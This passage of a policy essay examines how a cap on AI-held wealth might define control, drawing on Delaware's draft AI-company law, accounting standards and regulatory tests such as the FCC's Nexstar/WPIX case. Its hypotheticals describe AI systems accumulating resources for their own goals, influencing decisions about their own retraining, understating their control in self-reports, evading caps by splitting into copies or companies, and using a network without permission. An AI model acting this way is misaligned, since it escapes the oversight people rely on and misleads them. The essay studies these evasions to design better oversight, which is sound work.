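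Even then, the AI wouldn't control Harbor under either standard, because it would still receive nothing. The same AI could run 100 such companies with combined assets of $5bn, and a cap based on the accounting definitions would count none of those assets.

### The dispute over the proposal

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the fullest public case for AICs. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to use AICs, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail and would push the business offshore or to anonymous networks that no court can reach. If an AI acts through a registered company, an injured party can at least sue the company.

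Their description of the draft doesn't quite match its text, which allows only the member to bring a case that enforces the company's rights. They write that an AIC can sue at the AI's direction, and Spotlight Delaware reports a similar remark by the draft's main author, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz. The restriction matters for control because a manager who can't take a customer to court is in a weaker position in a dispute over an unpaid bill.

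Delaware also has money at stake, since taxes and fees from companies bring in over $2bn a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the committee in June that a new type of company would add to this. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the programme co-wrote the case for it with the founder of the firm building it.

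Most of the criticism concerns the member's protection from liability. The member loses this protection if it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allows business it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Jenkins also reports that another legal commentator, Ann Lipton, doubts whether the protection would work.

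On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. TechSpot reports that Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee also complained of a lack of transparency. The complaint has some merit, because the draft exempts the records that companies submit to the programme from public-records requests. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

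Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November. Legislators aren't expected to consider it until 2027, and it would need three-fifths of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

None of these critics asks how much wealth an AI-run company should be able to build up. The draft sets a minimum but no maximum for a company's capital. If Delaware passed the draft and another law capped AI-held wealth, the cap's drafter would have to specify whether an AIC's assets count as the AI's.

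### Control without returns

An AI might want a company's money for a purpose other than getting rich. Suppose Harbor's AI is unpaid but cares a great deal about fusion research, and spends the company's $2m annual profit on a laboratory. After ten years it has directed $20m to a goal it chose. Its returns under IFRS 10 are zero, so by that standard it never controlled Harbor.

The IASB assumes that power is no use to a party that receives no returns. This is reasonable for companies and investors, which normally want money for themselves, but less safe for an AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that almost any long-term goal takes money, energy and computing power. An AI benefits from being able to use these for its goal, whether or not it owns them.

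An accountant could define "returns" broadly enough to cover some of these cases. If Harbor bought computers and the AI ran its own projects on them, the AI would get something from Harbor that nobody else gets. But the laboratory gives the AI nothing of this kind, so a broader definition would still not cover the laboratory.

One alternative is to drop the returns condition, so that an AI would control whatever it has the power to direct. This would catch the fusion enthusiast, but also many obedient systems. Take an AI that manages stock for 200 shops, each with $500,000 of goods. It orders what the owners want and passes all the profit to them. Without a returns condition, it would control $100m, ten times the cap in the Harbor case. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's AI committee, says Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its stock-trading platforms. A few large trades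 could put such an agent over the cap.

A legislature may want to limit how much property any AI can manage, perhaps because one faulty system could damage thousands of businesses. But that would be a cap on management rather than wealth, since it would apply even to an AI that never kept or redirected any money. Human fund managers direct billions of dollars for other people, and that money isn't considered their own wealth.

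Separating obedient AIs from the others is also hard. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI pursues a task as it understands it, and forms smaller goals that no human reviews. The stock-control AI might start favouring suppliers who share data with it because the data improves its forecasts. It would still be working for the shops, but it would also be building up something useful to itself.

Replacing the returns condition with a test of who decides where the proceeds go would be better than dropping it. The shop owners receive their profit and spend it as they like, so the AI isn't accumulating anything. At Harbor, the AI decides, and the money goes to the laboratory. If the owner had told the AI to fund fusion research, the decision would be the owner's, and the $20m shouldn't count against the AI.

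Under Delaware's draft, the member would usually count as the party in charge of the proceeds under this test, because it can order a payment to itself at any time. But the company can't make a payment that would take its cash below the minimum. With a $2m minimum and $2m in the bank, Harbor could pay out nothing, even with $8m of equity. An AI that kept Harbor's money in buildings and machines could therefore stop the member from withdrawing it, short of closing the company. An examiner should look at how much the member could take out this month, as well as its legal right to ask.

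### Control by advice

Replacing the returns condition doesn't help if the AI has no formal power. In the accounting tests, power comes from rights, but an AI with no rights can direct a business if the owner approves whatever it recommends.

Delaware's draft could produce this result one level up, at the member. The member has real powers over the AI, but if it is an ordinary company whose only director is a human who follows that AI's advice, the AI influences decisions about its own retraining and replacement. The ban on one AIC owning another doesn't prevent this, because the member isn't an AIC.

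The speed of AI makes meaningful approval difficult. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that her team's agents produce in a few minutes what might take her a couple of years to write. Suppose Harbor's AI makes 5,000 purchasing and pricing decisions a day. An owner who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 14 hours. In practice the owner would approve them in bulk, or set rules and look only at the exceptions. That is sensible, but the AI would then be making most of the decisions that determine Harbor's profit.

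A high approval rate doesn't prove that the AI is in charge. If the owner accepted 998 of the AI's last 1,000 proposals, the proposals may simply have been good, or the AI may have learned not to suggest things the owner dislikes. In the second case, the owner has a lot of influence without having to reject proposals.

Other evidence is more useful:

- what happened the last few times the owner disagreed with the AI
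- whether the owner gets information about the business from anyone else
- whether the owner can explain a recent large decision without asking the AI
- whether the business could keep running for a month if the AI were switched off.

An examiner with enough authority could go further and add deliberately bad proposals to the owner's approval queue. If the owner approves buying 40 forklifts for a warehouse with room for six, for example, the owner is not supervising. This test would be intrusive, and it should use only proposals that the examiner can stop before anyone acts on them.

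There is a strong argument against counting advice as control. People usually follow their accountants' advice, but nobody thinks the accountant owns the client's money, and the client is free to ignore the advice. It would also be hard to predict how a rule that counted influence would apply. An AI could exceed its cap just because its clients trusted it, and the best advisers would do so first.

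For that reason, even advice with a high approval rate should count as control only when the owner has no practical way to judge it or do without it. In that case, a cap could disregard the owner's right to refuse, just as IFRS 10 disregards rights that aren't substantive.

The problem also affects proposals that don't mention wealth. In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Hoel and Aguirre propose that natural persons must control AI systems. If control means having legal rights over the AI, Harbor's owner satisfies the rule even while approving everything the AI suggests. If it means making the important decisions, a great many businesses that use AI would be in breach. Such a rule needs a definition of control at least as much as a cap does, but it depends on whether a person controls the AI rather than whether the AI controls too much property. Both could be true of Harbor if the owner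 can switch the AI off but has no idea what it does with the company.

Advice can be even harder to separate from control in a private household. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) imagines Brad, a rich and lonely novelist who pays $5m for a superintelligent companion and depends on it for decades. Suppose the companion also pays his bills and chooses his investments, at first on his instructions. As he gets older and stops reading the statements, it alone would make decisions about his wealth, though everything would still be in his name. If they married, the companion could also become an owner, through joint property and inheritance without a will.

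Cheong opposes giving AI companions spousal status and proposes narrower legal rights for particular needs. A right to manage a partner's finances might qualify, but someone outside the household would need to check regularly how it was being used, since neither Brad nor the companion would have much reason to report that he had stopped paying attention. The companion's maker could also alter the companion at any time, so the examiner would have to check whether the company was influencing how it spent Brad's money.

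### An AI that reports on itself

IFRS 10 and ASC 810 were written for organisations that keep books and publish accounts. An AI has no accounts unless a law requires them. Even then, the accounts would start from the AI's own opinion of what it controls, and the AI would have an incentive to understate its control. Suppose an AI holds $9m, its cap is $10m, and the cap counts the gross assets of any entity it controls. Reporting that it controls Harbor would put it $49m over the limit, while reporting that it is only an adviser would keep it within the limit.

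Companies have hidden things from their accounts too, as Enron did, and auditors exist partly to catch this. But an auditor starts with the books, and it is easier to check a listed item than to find a missing one. If Harbor never appears in the AI's accounts, the auditor may never see the contract that makes it relevant.

The Delaware draft usefully requires the AI to document every action in a signed record. The member may read all of the company's records, and the official who runs the programme can demand them. The company's owner must keep them for at least two years after the test ends. The draft also presumes that an AI knows any fact it has stored or can work out from its training, and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did. If a cap included a similar presumption, an AI couldn't plead that it hadn't noticed how much property it was directing.

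The draft doesn't require an independent accountant to check the company's figures, and the AI could prepare them itself. The company may use any reasonable accounting method to decide whether it can afford a payment to its member. The member signs most official filings under penalty of perjury, but someone who suffers a loss because a filing was wrong can recover damages only from a person who knew it was wrong, and a member who trusted the AI's figures wouldn't have known.

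A complete log could also be too long to use. At 5,000 decisions a day, Harbor would produce about 1.8 million signed records a year. An examiner would almost certainly need software to search them, and should avoid using a copy of the same AI.

The better approach is to get the information from people with a different incentive. Harbor's bank has its own copy of the loan agreement and knows who negotiates with it. Suppliers know who places the orders. Owners can also help, but only in some circumstances. An owner being sued for something Harbor did would want to show that the AI made the decision alone, but would want to show the opposite when facing a forced sale under the cap. Statements from the lawsuit could therefore be very useful evidence in a dispute over the sale.

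False reports are also hard to penalize. A fine means little to an AI that owns nothing, and an owner who pays it may not have known the report was false. Ohio's approach of making a human or company responsible for everything an AI manages would give the owner a reason to check, but the examiner still wouldn't know what the AI controlled.

### Which AI is the controller

So far, Harbor has had a single AI, but in practice it might be run by several copies of one model, some smaller models from other companies and a few that exist for only a minute. Arbel and colleagues begin with a story about a homeowner in 2030 who accepts an offer from the Claude app to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and one of these AIs uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the AIs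 no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the connection or even how many took part.

A cap on AI-held wealth depends on how AIs are counted, and neither counting each copy separately nor counting all copies of a model as one AI is workable. If each copy has its own $10m limit, an AI directing $50m can stay within the cap by making five copies and giving each a fifth. If all copies share one limit, a million strangers who each let their assistant manage $100 would together bring the model's total to $100m, ten times the cap.

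Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action by an AI to the human behind it, much as banks have to know their customers. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI from another, so that a court can penalise the one that did the damage. They think both are necessary because AIs make many decisions that no human sees, and punishing the owner won't always change what the AI does.

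The proposed solution is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an action counts as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can give other AIs different limited permissions, such as ordering stationery or borrowing money.

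The certificate establishes thin identity, since every valid action can be traced to the A-corp and its owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop through incentives. The AIs in charge need the A-corp's money and computing power for their goals, so they won't want to share control with an AI that might use those resources for something else. Some will choose badly, and their A-corps will waste their resources and go out of business. In time, the surviving A-corps should be those that pursue consistent goals and respond to fines much as ordinary companies do.

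The certificate is the most useful part of this idea for a cap. It would let an examiner see which assets belong to an A-corp and which AI had permission to sell them, without deciding whether 18 copies of Claude are one AI or 18. A $10m limit on each A-corp would also be easy to state and check.

The owners of an A-corp are human, so a cap on its assets limits what humans own through AI-run companies. It doesn't show what the AI controls elsewhere. An AI that manages an A-corp with $9m could still run Harbor under a contract, or advise Harbor's owner, and Harbor's assets would not appear in the A-corp's accounts.

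A cap would also work against the process that is meant to produce thick identity. Arbel and colleagues give reasons for AIs with different goals to keep apart, but AIs with the same goals have no similar reason to stay in one company. A cap of $10m per A-corp would give them a good reason to spread out. Six A-corps with $9m each could pursue the same plan with $54m while staying under the limit, and their owners might be six strangers. An examiner would have to add up the companies' holdings, which means deciding when separate AIs are acting as one, the question the A-corp was supposed to avoid.

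The claim that badly organised A-corps will fail is also a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. It is plausible, because companies that let untrustworthy people spend their money tend to run out of it. But bankruptcy could take years, and an AI might do a lot of damage with a badly organised A-corp in the meantime.

Delaware's AICs are fairly close to A-corps, but it would be harder to find out who runs them. Each company's public certificate must name the member and state that an AI manages the business, but it doesn't name the AI, and the draft forbids adding any other information. A summary of the AI's training goes in the operating agreement, which the company doesn't have to file publicly. One AI could therefore manage dozens of AICs without the public register showing any connection between them.

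The member may also retrain the AI or replace it with another. If Harbor's AI has directed $50m since January and the member retrains it in June, lawmakers have to decide whether the retrained AI counts as the same AI or a new one under the cap. Treating every retrained AI as new would let an owner reset the count with a minor update. A safer rule would attach the count to the role of managing Harbor and carry it over unless the new AI is independent of the old one. A different name wouldn't be enough to establish independence, since two versions of a model may well make the same decisions.

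## Control tests written to enforce ownership limits

An AI that runs Harbor for no pay doesn't control it under either accounting standard, because both require some exposure to the company's gains or losses. Regulators who enforce ownership limits usually don't require this. American law restricts who may control banks, airlines and television stations, and the officials who apply it care more about who makes the decisions than who gets the profit.

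They also deal with companies that want as much control as they can get without exceeding the ownership limit. In a well-documented case from US television, a company that had reached its limit ran a New York station whose licence belonged to a much smaller company.

### The 39% audience cap

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American broadcasters. Its *Multiple ownership* rule (2021) bars it from giving anyone a commercial television licence that would leave them with a "cognizable interest" in stations reaching more than 39% of the country's television households. A station counts as reaching every household in its market, whether or not anyone there watches it, and each market counts once. A station on the higher (UHF) channels counts as reaching only half the households in its market, a discount that dates from when those signals were weaker.

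A company's measured reach depends heavily on the counting method. In April 2024, the FCC's *Consent to Assign the License of WADL(TV)* (2024) put the reach of Nexstar, the largest owner of stations, at 39.2%. Nexstar's company profile put it at more than 68%, which included stations Nexstar ran for partners and presumably ignored the discount. The 39.2% wasn't itself a breach, because the rule allows a company to pass 39% through population growth.

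A cognizable interest covers much more than ownership. An officer or director of a station's owner has one even without holding any shares. Anyone with 5% of the votes also has one, though the threshold is 20% for banks, insurers and investment companies. If a trust holds the shares, they count as held by anyone who can vote them or replace the trustee at will.

The rule is far more lenient about votes that someone could acquire later. Options, warrants and convertible debt don't count "unless and until conversion is effected". Under this rule, Harbor's AI could hold its note for ten years without any of the 80% counting.

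### When contracts and loans count

The FCC has separate rules for influence that comes from contracts. If a company owns one television station and supplies more than 15% of the broadcast time of another in the same market, the FCC treats it as having an interest in both. The other station's owner must certify that it keeps ultimate control of that station's finances, staff and programmes. The rule doesn't cover a company that runs a station in a market where it owns none, so a company could extend its national reach this way.

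The FCC's equity/debt plus rule, adopted in an order published in the Federal Register (1999), covers part of that gap. According to a later FCC order, local stations had complained that the national networks were extending their reach through interests structured not to count. The rule adds together everything a party has put into a station's owner, including non-voting shares and loans. The total counts as an interest if it exceeds 33% of the owner's assets and the party also either supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming or has an interest in another station in the same market.

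Neither condition is enough alone. A bank that lends most of the price of a station doesn't count as an owner, and neither does a studio that supplies all the station's programmes. But a party that does both can threaten to call in the loan if the station wants to show something else.

Harbor's AI would meet one of this test's two conditions. It supplies all of Harbor's management, which is comparable to supplying a station's programmes, but its $7m note is only 14% of Harbor's $50m of assets. The rule would apply only if the AI had more than $16.5m in Harbor. The rule for officers would apply if Harbor appointed the AI chief executive, but not if Harbor hired it as an outside contractor with the same powers.

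### How Nexstar came to run WPIX

WPIX is a television station in New York, the country's largest market. Nexstar acquired it by buying Tribune Media in 2019 and sold it and seven other stations to Scripps, another broadcaster, to comply with federal rules. NextTV's *Mission Broadcasting to Buy WPIX from Scripps* reports that Nexstar kept an option to buy WPIX back, then transferred the option to Mission Broadcasting, which used it to buy the station for $75m plus interest. The FCC approved the purchase in 2020.

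Mission is a private company with two shareholders, Nancie Smith (51%) and Dennis Thatcher (49%). By 2024 it held licences for 29 stations in 26 markets, and Nexstar helped run every station. Nexstar also owned a station in each of those markets except New York, so Mission's stations in the other 25 added little or nothing to Nexstar's national reach.

The WADL order describes the financial ties between the two companies:

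| Arrangement | What Nexstar got |
|---|---|
| Agreement to programme and operate WPIX | All of the station's revenue |
| Guarantee and collateral for the loan that bought WPIX | A financial interest in Mission, and a say in how it borrowed |
| Options on each of Mission's stations | The right to buy any of them at any time, if the FCC agreed |
| Option on all of Mission's stock, running to 2028 | The whole company, for as little as $100,000 if Mission had enough debt |
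| Service agreements across Mission's stations | Nearly all the cash left after Mission paid its costs and debts |

Comcast, a cable company that carries WPIX, complained to the FCC. The Desk, a media news site, reports that the FCC found that Nexstar hired and disciplined WPIX's staff, evaluated its budgets and made its programming agreements. Nexstar also negotiated the fees that cable and satellite companies paid to carry the station. The FCC later described this practice as unwritten and undisclosed.

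On 21 March 2024 the FCC issued a notice of apparent liability, a preliminary finding to which the accused company can respond. The FCC found that Nexstar had de facto control of WPIX through its programming, staff and finances, and that this pushed Nexstar over the cap. It reached the same result under the equity/debt plus rule, because Nexstar supplied the programmes and had put up collateral for the loan.

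The FCC proposed penalties of $1,224,790 for Nexstar and $612,395 for Mission, according to TV Tech's *FCC Fines Nexstar, Mission Broadcasting for Station Ownership Violations in WPIX Investigation*. Nexstar's annual revenue was about $5bn, so its penalty equaled roughly two hours' revenue. The rest of the remedy was much more serious because, within a year, either Mission had to sell WPIX to an independent buyer or Nexstar had to buy it and sell enough other stations to get back under the cap.

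Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024) reports that Nexstar called the notice an unlawful attempt to overturn the 2020 approval and said the FCC had changed its rules without warning. The FCC had seen the programming agreement before approving the purchase. Nexstar's complaint is fair for the written terms, since a company can't plan if a regulator accepts a contract and later penalises the company for it. The complaint is weaker for the carriage negotiations, which the FCC hadn't been told about.

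Brendan Carr, then a Republican commissioner and now the FCC's chairman, agreed that Nexstar "may be exercising too much control over WPIX", according to The Desk, but warned against undermining reasonable reliance on earlier decisions. The FCC stressed that its finding was limited to the facts of this case. But other broadcasters still had reason to worry about their own "sidecars", the industry's term for companies like Mission, as Communications Daily's *Nexstar, Mission $1.8 Million NAL Creates Uncertainty for Other Broadcasters* (2024) explains.

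### Conditions on a second station

A month after the WPIX notice, FCC staff had to decide whether Mission could buy WADL, a small Detroit station, for $75m. Nexstar had no station in Detroit either. It would guarantee Mission's loan, sell all of WADL's advertising for 30% of the revenue and provide most other services for $155,500 a month. Mission could also pay Nexstar a "performance bonus" of any size, and Nexstar would have an option to buy the station.

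The FCC objected to the combination of these contracts, though it found that none broke a rule by itself and that it had approved many like them. According to the order, the FCC's attribution rules measure a party's potential influence, while a finding of de facto control requires that the party has actually taken control.

The option shows why the staff were suspicious. Nexstar would pay either the amount of Mission's debt or what was left after subtracting that debt from seven times WADL's annual cash flow, whichever was higher. Suppose WADL produced $12m a year, making it worth $84m at that multiple, and Mission owed $60m. Subtracting the debt leaves $24m, so Nexstar would pay the higher figure of $60m, all of which Mission would need for its lenders. A sale at $84m would have left Mission with $24m, but it couldn't sell to anyone else without Nexstar's consent. Mission would have had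 little reason to improve the station.

The staff approved the purchase on several conditions:

- Mission couldn't use any loan, guarantee or collateral from Nexstar, either to buy WADL or to run it.
- Mission had to keep at least 70% of the advertising revenue.
- Nexstar's service fee had to be fixed, with no performance bonus.
- Nexstar couldn't hold an option on the station.

Under the accounting standards, accountants check whether the party making the decisions gains or loses financially, while the FCC uses these conditions to check whether the nominal owner still has enough at stake to make its own decisions. The FCC's approach works well for exposing an owner who is only a front, but it would not flag a Delaware AI company, because the company's human or corporate member takes all the profit.

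Nexstar consolidated Mission in its accounts as a variable interest entity, citing its service agreements, its guarantee, its options and its power over Mission's advertising sales. Mission argued that this was irrelevant because the definition of control in securities law didn't bind the FCC. In its order, the FCC treated the consolidation as a sign of how close the companies were, but not as decisive. Nexstar could therefore report a controlling financial interest in Mission to its investors while Mission told the FCC that it was independent, and both statements could be correct under the definitions that applied to them.

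### The cap in late 2026

The cap itself may soon disappear. In March 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau waived the national cap to let Nexstar buy TEGNA, another large broadcaster. The combined company would have 259 stations after selling six, according to the approval order. In a statement, the FCC said that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had already held the cap to be an agency rule and not a firm statutory limit. That court dismissed appeals against the approval in July, according to *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026).

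On 6 August the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the cap. Cobb and Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Votes to Repeal National Broadcast Ownership Cap*, reported that the $6.2bn merger was still legally unresolved that day. The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 (Federal Register, 2026), so the cap is still formally in force. After that date, the FCC plans to judge each large deal separately.

A coalition of unions and non-profit groups led by Free Press has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, to suspend the repeal. The coalition argues that Congress fixed the limit at 39% in 2004 (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). The FCC answers that the 2004 law only directed it to "modify its rules", and that the power to modify rules includes the power to change them again. Two pay-television trade groups have brought their own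 challenges in the D.C. Circuit (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

Given the dispute, a drafter who wants a cap on AI-held wealth to last should put the number in the statute and state who, if anyone, may waive it. Otherwise the parties closest to the cap will have a strong reason to lobby the regulator to loosen it.

### The Federal Reserve's tiers

US banking law separates banks from most other businesses. A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company, which can do little besides banking and finance and is supervised by the Federal Reserve. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares, if it controls the election of most directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

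That last phrase is vague, and for decades investors had to work out its meaning from old decisions and conversations with staff. In 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that sets out when it will presume a controlling influence. The more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it may have:

| Investor's share of the votes | Business with the investor, as a share of the company's revenue or expenses | Senior managers who also work for the investor |
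|---|---|---|
| 5% to 9.99% | Presumed control at 10% | Presumed control if there is more than one, or if one is chief executive |
| 10% to 14.99% | Presumed control at 5% | The same |
| 15% to 24.99% | Presumed control at 2% | Presumed control if there are any |

An investor with 5% or more of the votes also triggers the presumption if its representatives fill a quarter of the board, or if a contract lets it significantly restrict the company's main decisions. Other presumptions apply even to investors with no votes. One covers anyone with an agreement to direct a company's general management or core business decisions. Another covers an investor with a third of the company's total equity, and debt can count as equity if its terms make it equivalent in practice. A company that consolidates another under US accounting rules is also presumed to control it. The FCC treated consolidation as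 a clue, but here it would be enough to shift the burden of proof.

The rule counts options and convertible debt as if the holder had already exercised them. Unlike IFRS 10, it does this regardless of whether exercise would be profitable, and unlike Rule 13d-3, it has no 60-day limit. This is harsh on an investor whose option is nearly worthless, but it means investors gain no advantage by adding a notice period to a convertible note. There are exceptions, including one for some non-voting shares that can become voting shares only after a sale to an unrelated buyer.

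An investor can try to rebut a presumption of control with evidence and ask for a hearing. An investor with less than 10% of the votes who triggers none of these presumptions is presumed not to have control. The Federal Reserve can still find a controlling influence in an arrangement the presumptions don't cover, though it said it wouldn't normally expect to.

### Foreign investors and airlines

The federal Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its definition of control, in 31 CFR 800.208, sets no minimum ownership percentage. Control is the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses it. The power can come from shares, board seats, proxies, contracts, informal arrangements to act together, or "other means".

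The regulation lists examples of important matters, such as selling the main assets, closing a factory, approving the budget, signing large contracts and appointing senior managers. It also lists minority investor protections that don't amount to control, including the power to block a sale of substantially all the assets. A drafter could use both lists to separate decisions about running a business from vetoes that only protect an investment.

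CFIUS decides whether to count an option by considering how soon the holder could convert it, whether conversion depends on something the holder controls, and whether anyone can tell in advance what rights the holder would get. All three factors favor counting Harbor's note, since the AI can convert it today without anyone's permission and would get 80%. An ordinary loan counts only if it gives the lender rights typical of a shareholder, but CFIUS may reconsider if a default is about to give the lender control.

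US airlines must meet both numerical limits and an open-ended test of control. US citizens must hold at least 75% of an airline's votes, and its president and two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers must be citizens. Citizens must also have "actual control" of the airline. The Department of Transportation finds a breach of this test if a foreign party has a substantial ability to influence the airline, and it considers vetoes, buy-out clauses, loans and important contracts as well as shares.

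Virgin America met the 75% requirement when it applied in 2005 to start flying. Richard Branson's Virgin Group, which is British, had only a minority of the votes. But it had helped to create and finance the airline, recruited its chief executive, Fred Reid, and licensed the Virgin name to it. The department tentatively refused the application in December 2006 because these ties together suggested foreign control.

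The airline then put Virgin Group's shares in a voting trust, reduced the group's role on the board and changed its loan and brand agreements. The department still wanted Reid to leave, and it approved the airline on that basis in May 2007. Flights began in August. The department got these changes without having to prove that Branson had ever given the airline an order, because an airline can't fly until it has shown that it qualifies. The FCC had the same advantage with WADL, but with WPIX it needed evidence of a breach because Mission already had the licence.

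### Decisive and material influence

Under the EU's merger regulation, a company controls another if rights, contracts or "any other means" give it the possibility of exercising decisive influence. The European Commission's guidance says that an option doesn't normally give control by itself unless a binding agreement requires the holder to exercise it soon. A contract can give control if it lasts long enough and gives the holder much the same power over the other company's management and resources as owning the shares would. Harbor's ten-year management contract probably qualifies.

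British merger law recognizes three levels of influence. Material influence means a company can affect another's policy, de facto control means it in effect determines that policy, and a controlling interest normally means it holds most of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger, which the CMA may investigate.

In March 2025 the CMA used these levels in its decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested about $13bn, supplied most of OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and within days he was back at OpenAI. The CMA began looking into the partnership in December 2023.

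The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft, but by early 2025 it had more freedom to buy computing from others. Without a change in Microsoft's level of control, the CMA had no new merger to investigate. It added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

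The distinction is useful for a cap because a legislature could attach different consequences to different levels. An AI with material influence over a company might have to report that influence, while only control would count towards the limit. But the decision also shows how hard it is to tell the levels apart. Few people outside the two companies could have said in advance whether Altman's return proved that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy or only that most of the staff wanted him back.

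### The rules compared

| Rule | Legal test | Options and convertible debt | Loans and contracts | Needs a share in returns? | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC attribution rules | Fixed thresholds, such as 5% of votes | Ignored until conversion | Count above 33% of assets, if the party also supplies programmes or has a station in the same market | No | The applicant for a licence; the FCC for a penalty |
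| FCC de facto control | Actual control of programmes, staff and finances | Evidence, especially if they leave the owner no profit | Considered together | No, but it matters whether the owner has one | The same |
| Federal Reserve | 25% of votes, or a controlling influence | Counted as if exercised | A management agreement is enough for a presumption | No | The investor, once a presumption applies |
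| CFIUS | Power to decide important matters | Depends on how soon and how certain conversion is | Contracts count; ordinary loans don't | No | CFIUS decides, and courts can't review the president's order to block a deal |
| US airlines | 75% citizen votes and actual control by citizens | Evidence of influence | Considered together | No | The airline |
| EU mergers | Possibility of decisive influence | Rarely enough alone | Long contracts over management can be enough | No | The Commission, though companies must notify it of large deals |
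| UK mergers | Material influence, de facto control or a controlling interest | Can help to show material influence | Considered together | No | The CMA |

None of these rules requires the controller to share in the profit. That supports dropping the profit condition from a cap, but the regulators have an easier job than an examiner of AI systems would. There are only a few thousand American banks and television stations, and few people run one purely to carry out somebody else's wishes. AI systems already do this for many ordinary businesses.

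### Harbor under two of the rules

The Federal Reserve's rule and the FCC's test of de facto control differ most. One relies on fixed presumptions and counts rights that nobody has used, while the other is an open standard and depends on what the parties have done. Adapted to Harbor, with its budgets, staff and prices in place of a station's programmes, they would probably give these results:

| What the AI has | Federal Reserve rule | FCC's de facto control test |
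|---|---|---|
| Both contracts, as described | Control, because the note counts as 80% of the votes | Control, because the AI runs the staff and finances |
| The convertible note alone | Control | No control, unless the AI uses the note to make Harbor's decisions |
| The same, but conversion takes 90 days | Control | The same |
| The management contract for a flat market fee, and no loan | Presumed control | Probably control, although the owner keeps the profit |
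| An unpaid role running Harbor as a Delaware AI company | Presumed control | Unclear, because the member takes all the profit and can replace the AI |
| No contract, but the owner approves everything it proposes | No presumption | Possibly control, if the records show that the AI really decides |
| An ordinary $7m loan alone | No control, unless its terms make it equivalent to equity | No control |

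The Federal Reserve's rule is better at catching an AI that hasn't yet done anything, because it would count the 80% on the day the AI acquired the note. If the AI held only the note and was on good terms with the owner, the FCC would have to wait for the AI to interfere, and a threat made in private might leave no evidence.

The FCC's test works better when there is no contract to examine. WPIX had a written agreement that the FCC had seen, but much of the evidence concerned what Nexstar's employees did each week. An examiner could study Harbor the same way, by finding out who disciplines its staff, revises its budget and negotiates with its suppliers.

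Both rules would cover too many obedient systems. The stock-control AI with 200 shops has an agreement to make some of each shop's core decisions, so the Federal Reserve's presumption might well apply to it. A cap could keep the presumption and let the AI rebut it by showing that the shop owners decide where the money goes. Records showing this would be much easier to produce for 200 independent shopkeepers than for one owner who approves whatever the AI suggests.

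### Fixed presumptions and open standards

A fixed presumption lets people work out whether a deal would be presumed to give them control before they sign it. An AI or its lawyer could read the Federal Reserve's tiers and know that an investor with 12% of the votes must keep its business with the company below 5% of the company's revenue and expenses. An official can check that from a few documents, which matters if there are thousands of AIs. It is also fairer to penalise someone for exceeding a published limit than for misjudging a vague phrase.

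However, the same investor can stay under the threshold by stopping at 4.9%. Broadcasters had decades to learn how to structure deals around the attribution rules, as the contracts between Nexstar and Mission show. The options didn't count because nobody had exercised them, and the programming agreement alone didn't count because Nexstar owned no other station in New York. In the FCC's preliminary view, Nexstar did fall under the equity/debt plus rule, but only because it had put up collateral. If the loan had been slightly different, the FCC might have had only the open test to rely on.

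Open standards cover arrangements that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, but they take a long time to apply. The FCC issued its WPIX notice more than three years after approving the purchase. The CMA took 15 months to review Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, which changed enough in that time to affect the decision. An AI could take control of a company, spend its money and give up control in less than 15 months.

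The FCC made the best case for judging each deal separately in the notice repealing its cap. It argued that a blanket limit stops it from approving a combination that would serve the public, however strong the evidence, and that it can still reject a harmful deal without one. This argument has some merit for television, where a merger might save a failing local station, but it is a poor reason to remove a wealth cap. Without a numerical limit, no AI would be in violation until a regulator had investigated it and won its case. The outcome would also depend on who ran the regulator. The FCC tried to make Nexstar give up one station in 2024, and two years later it let the company buy dozens.

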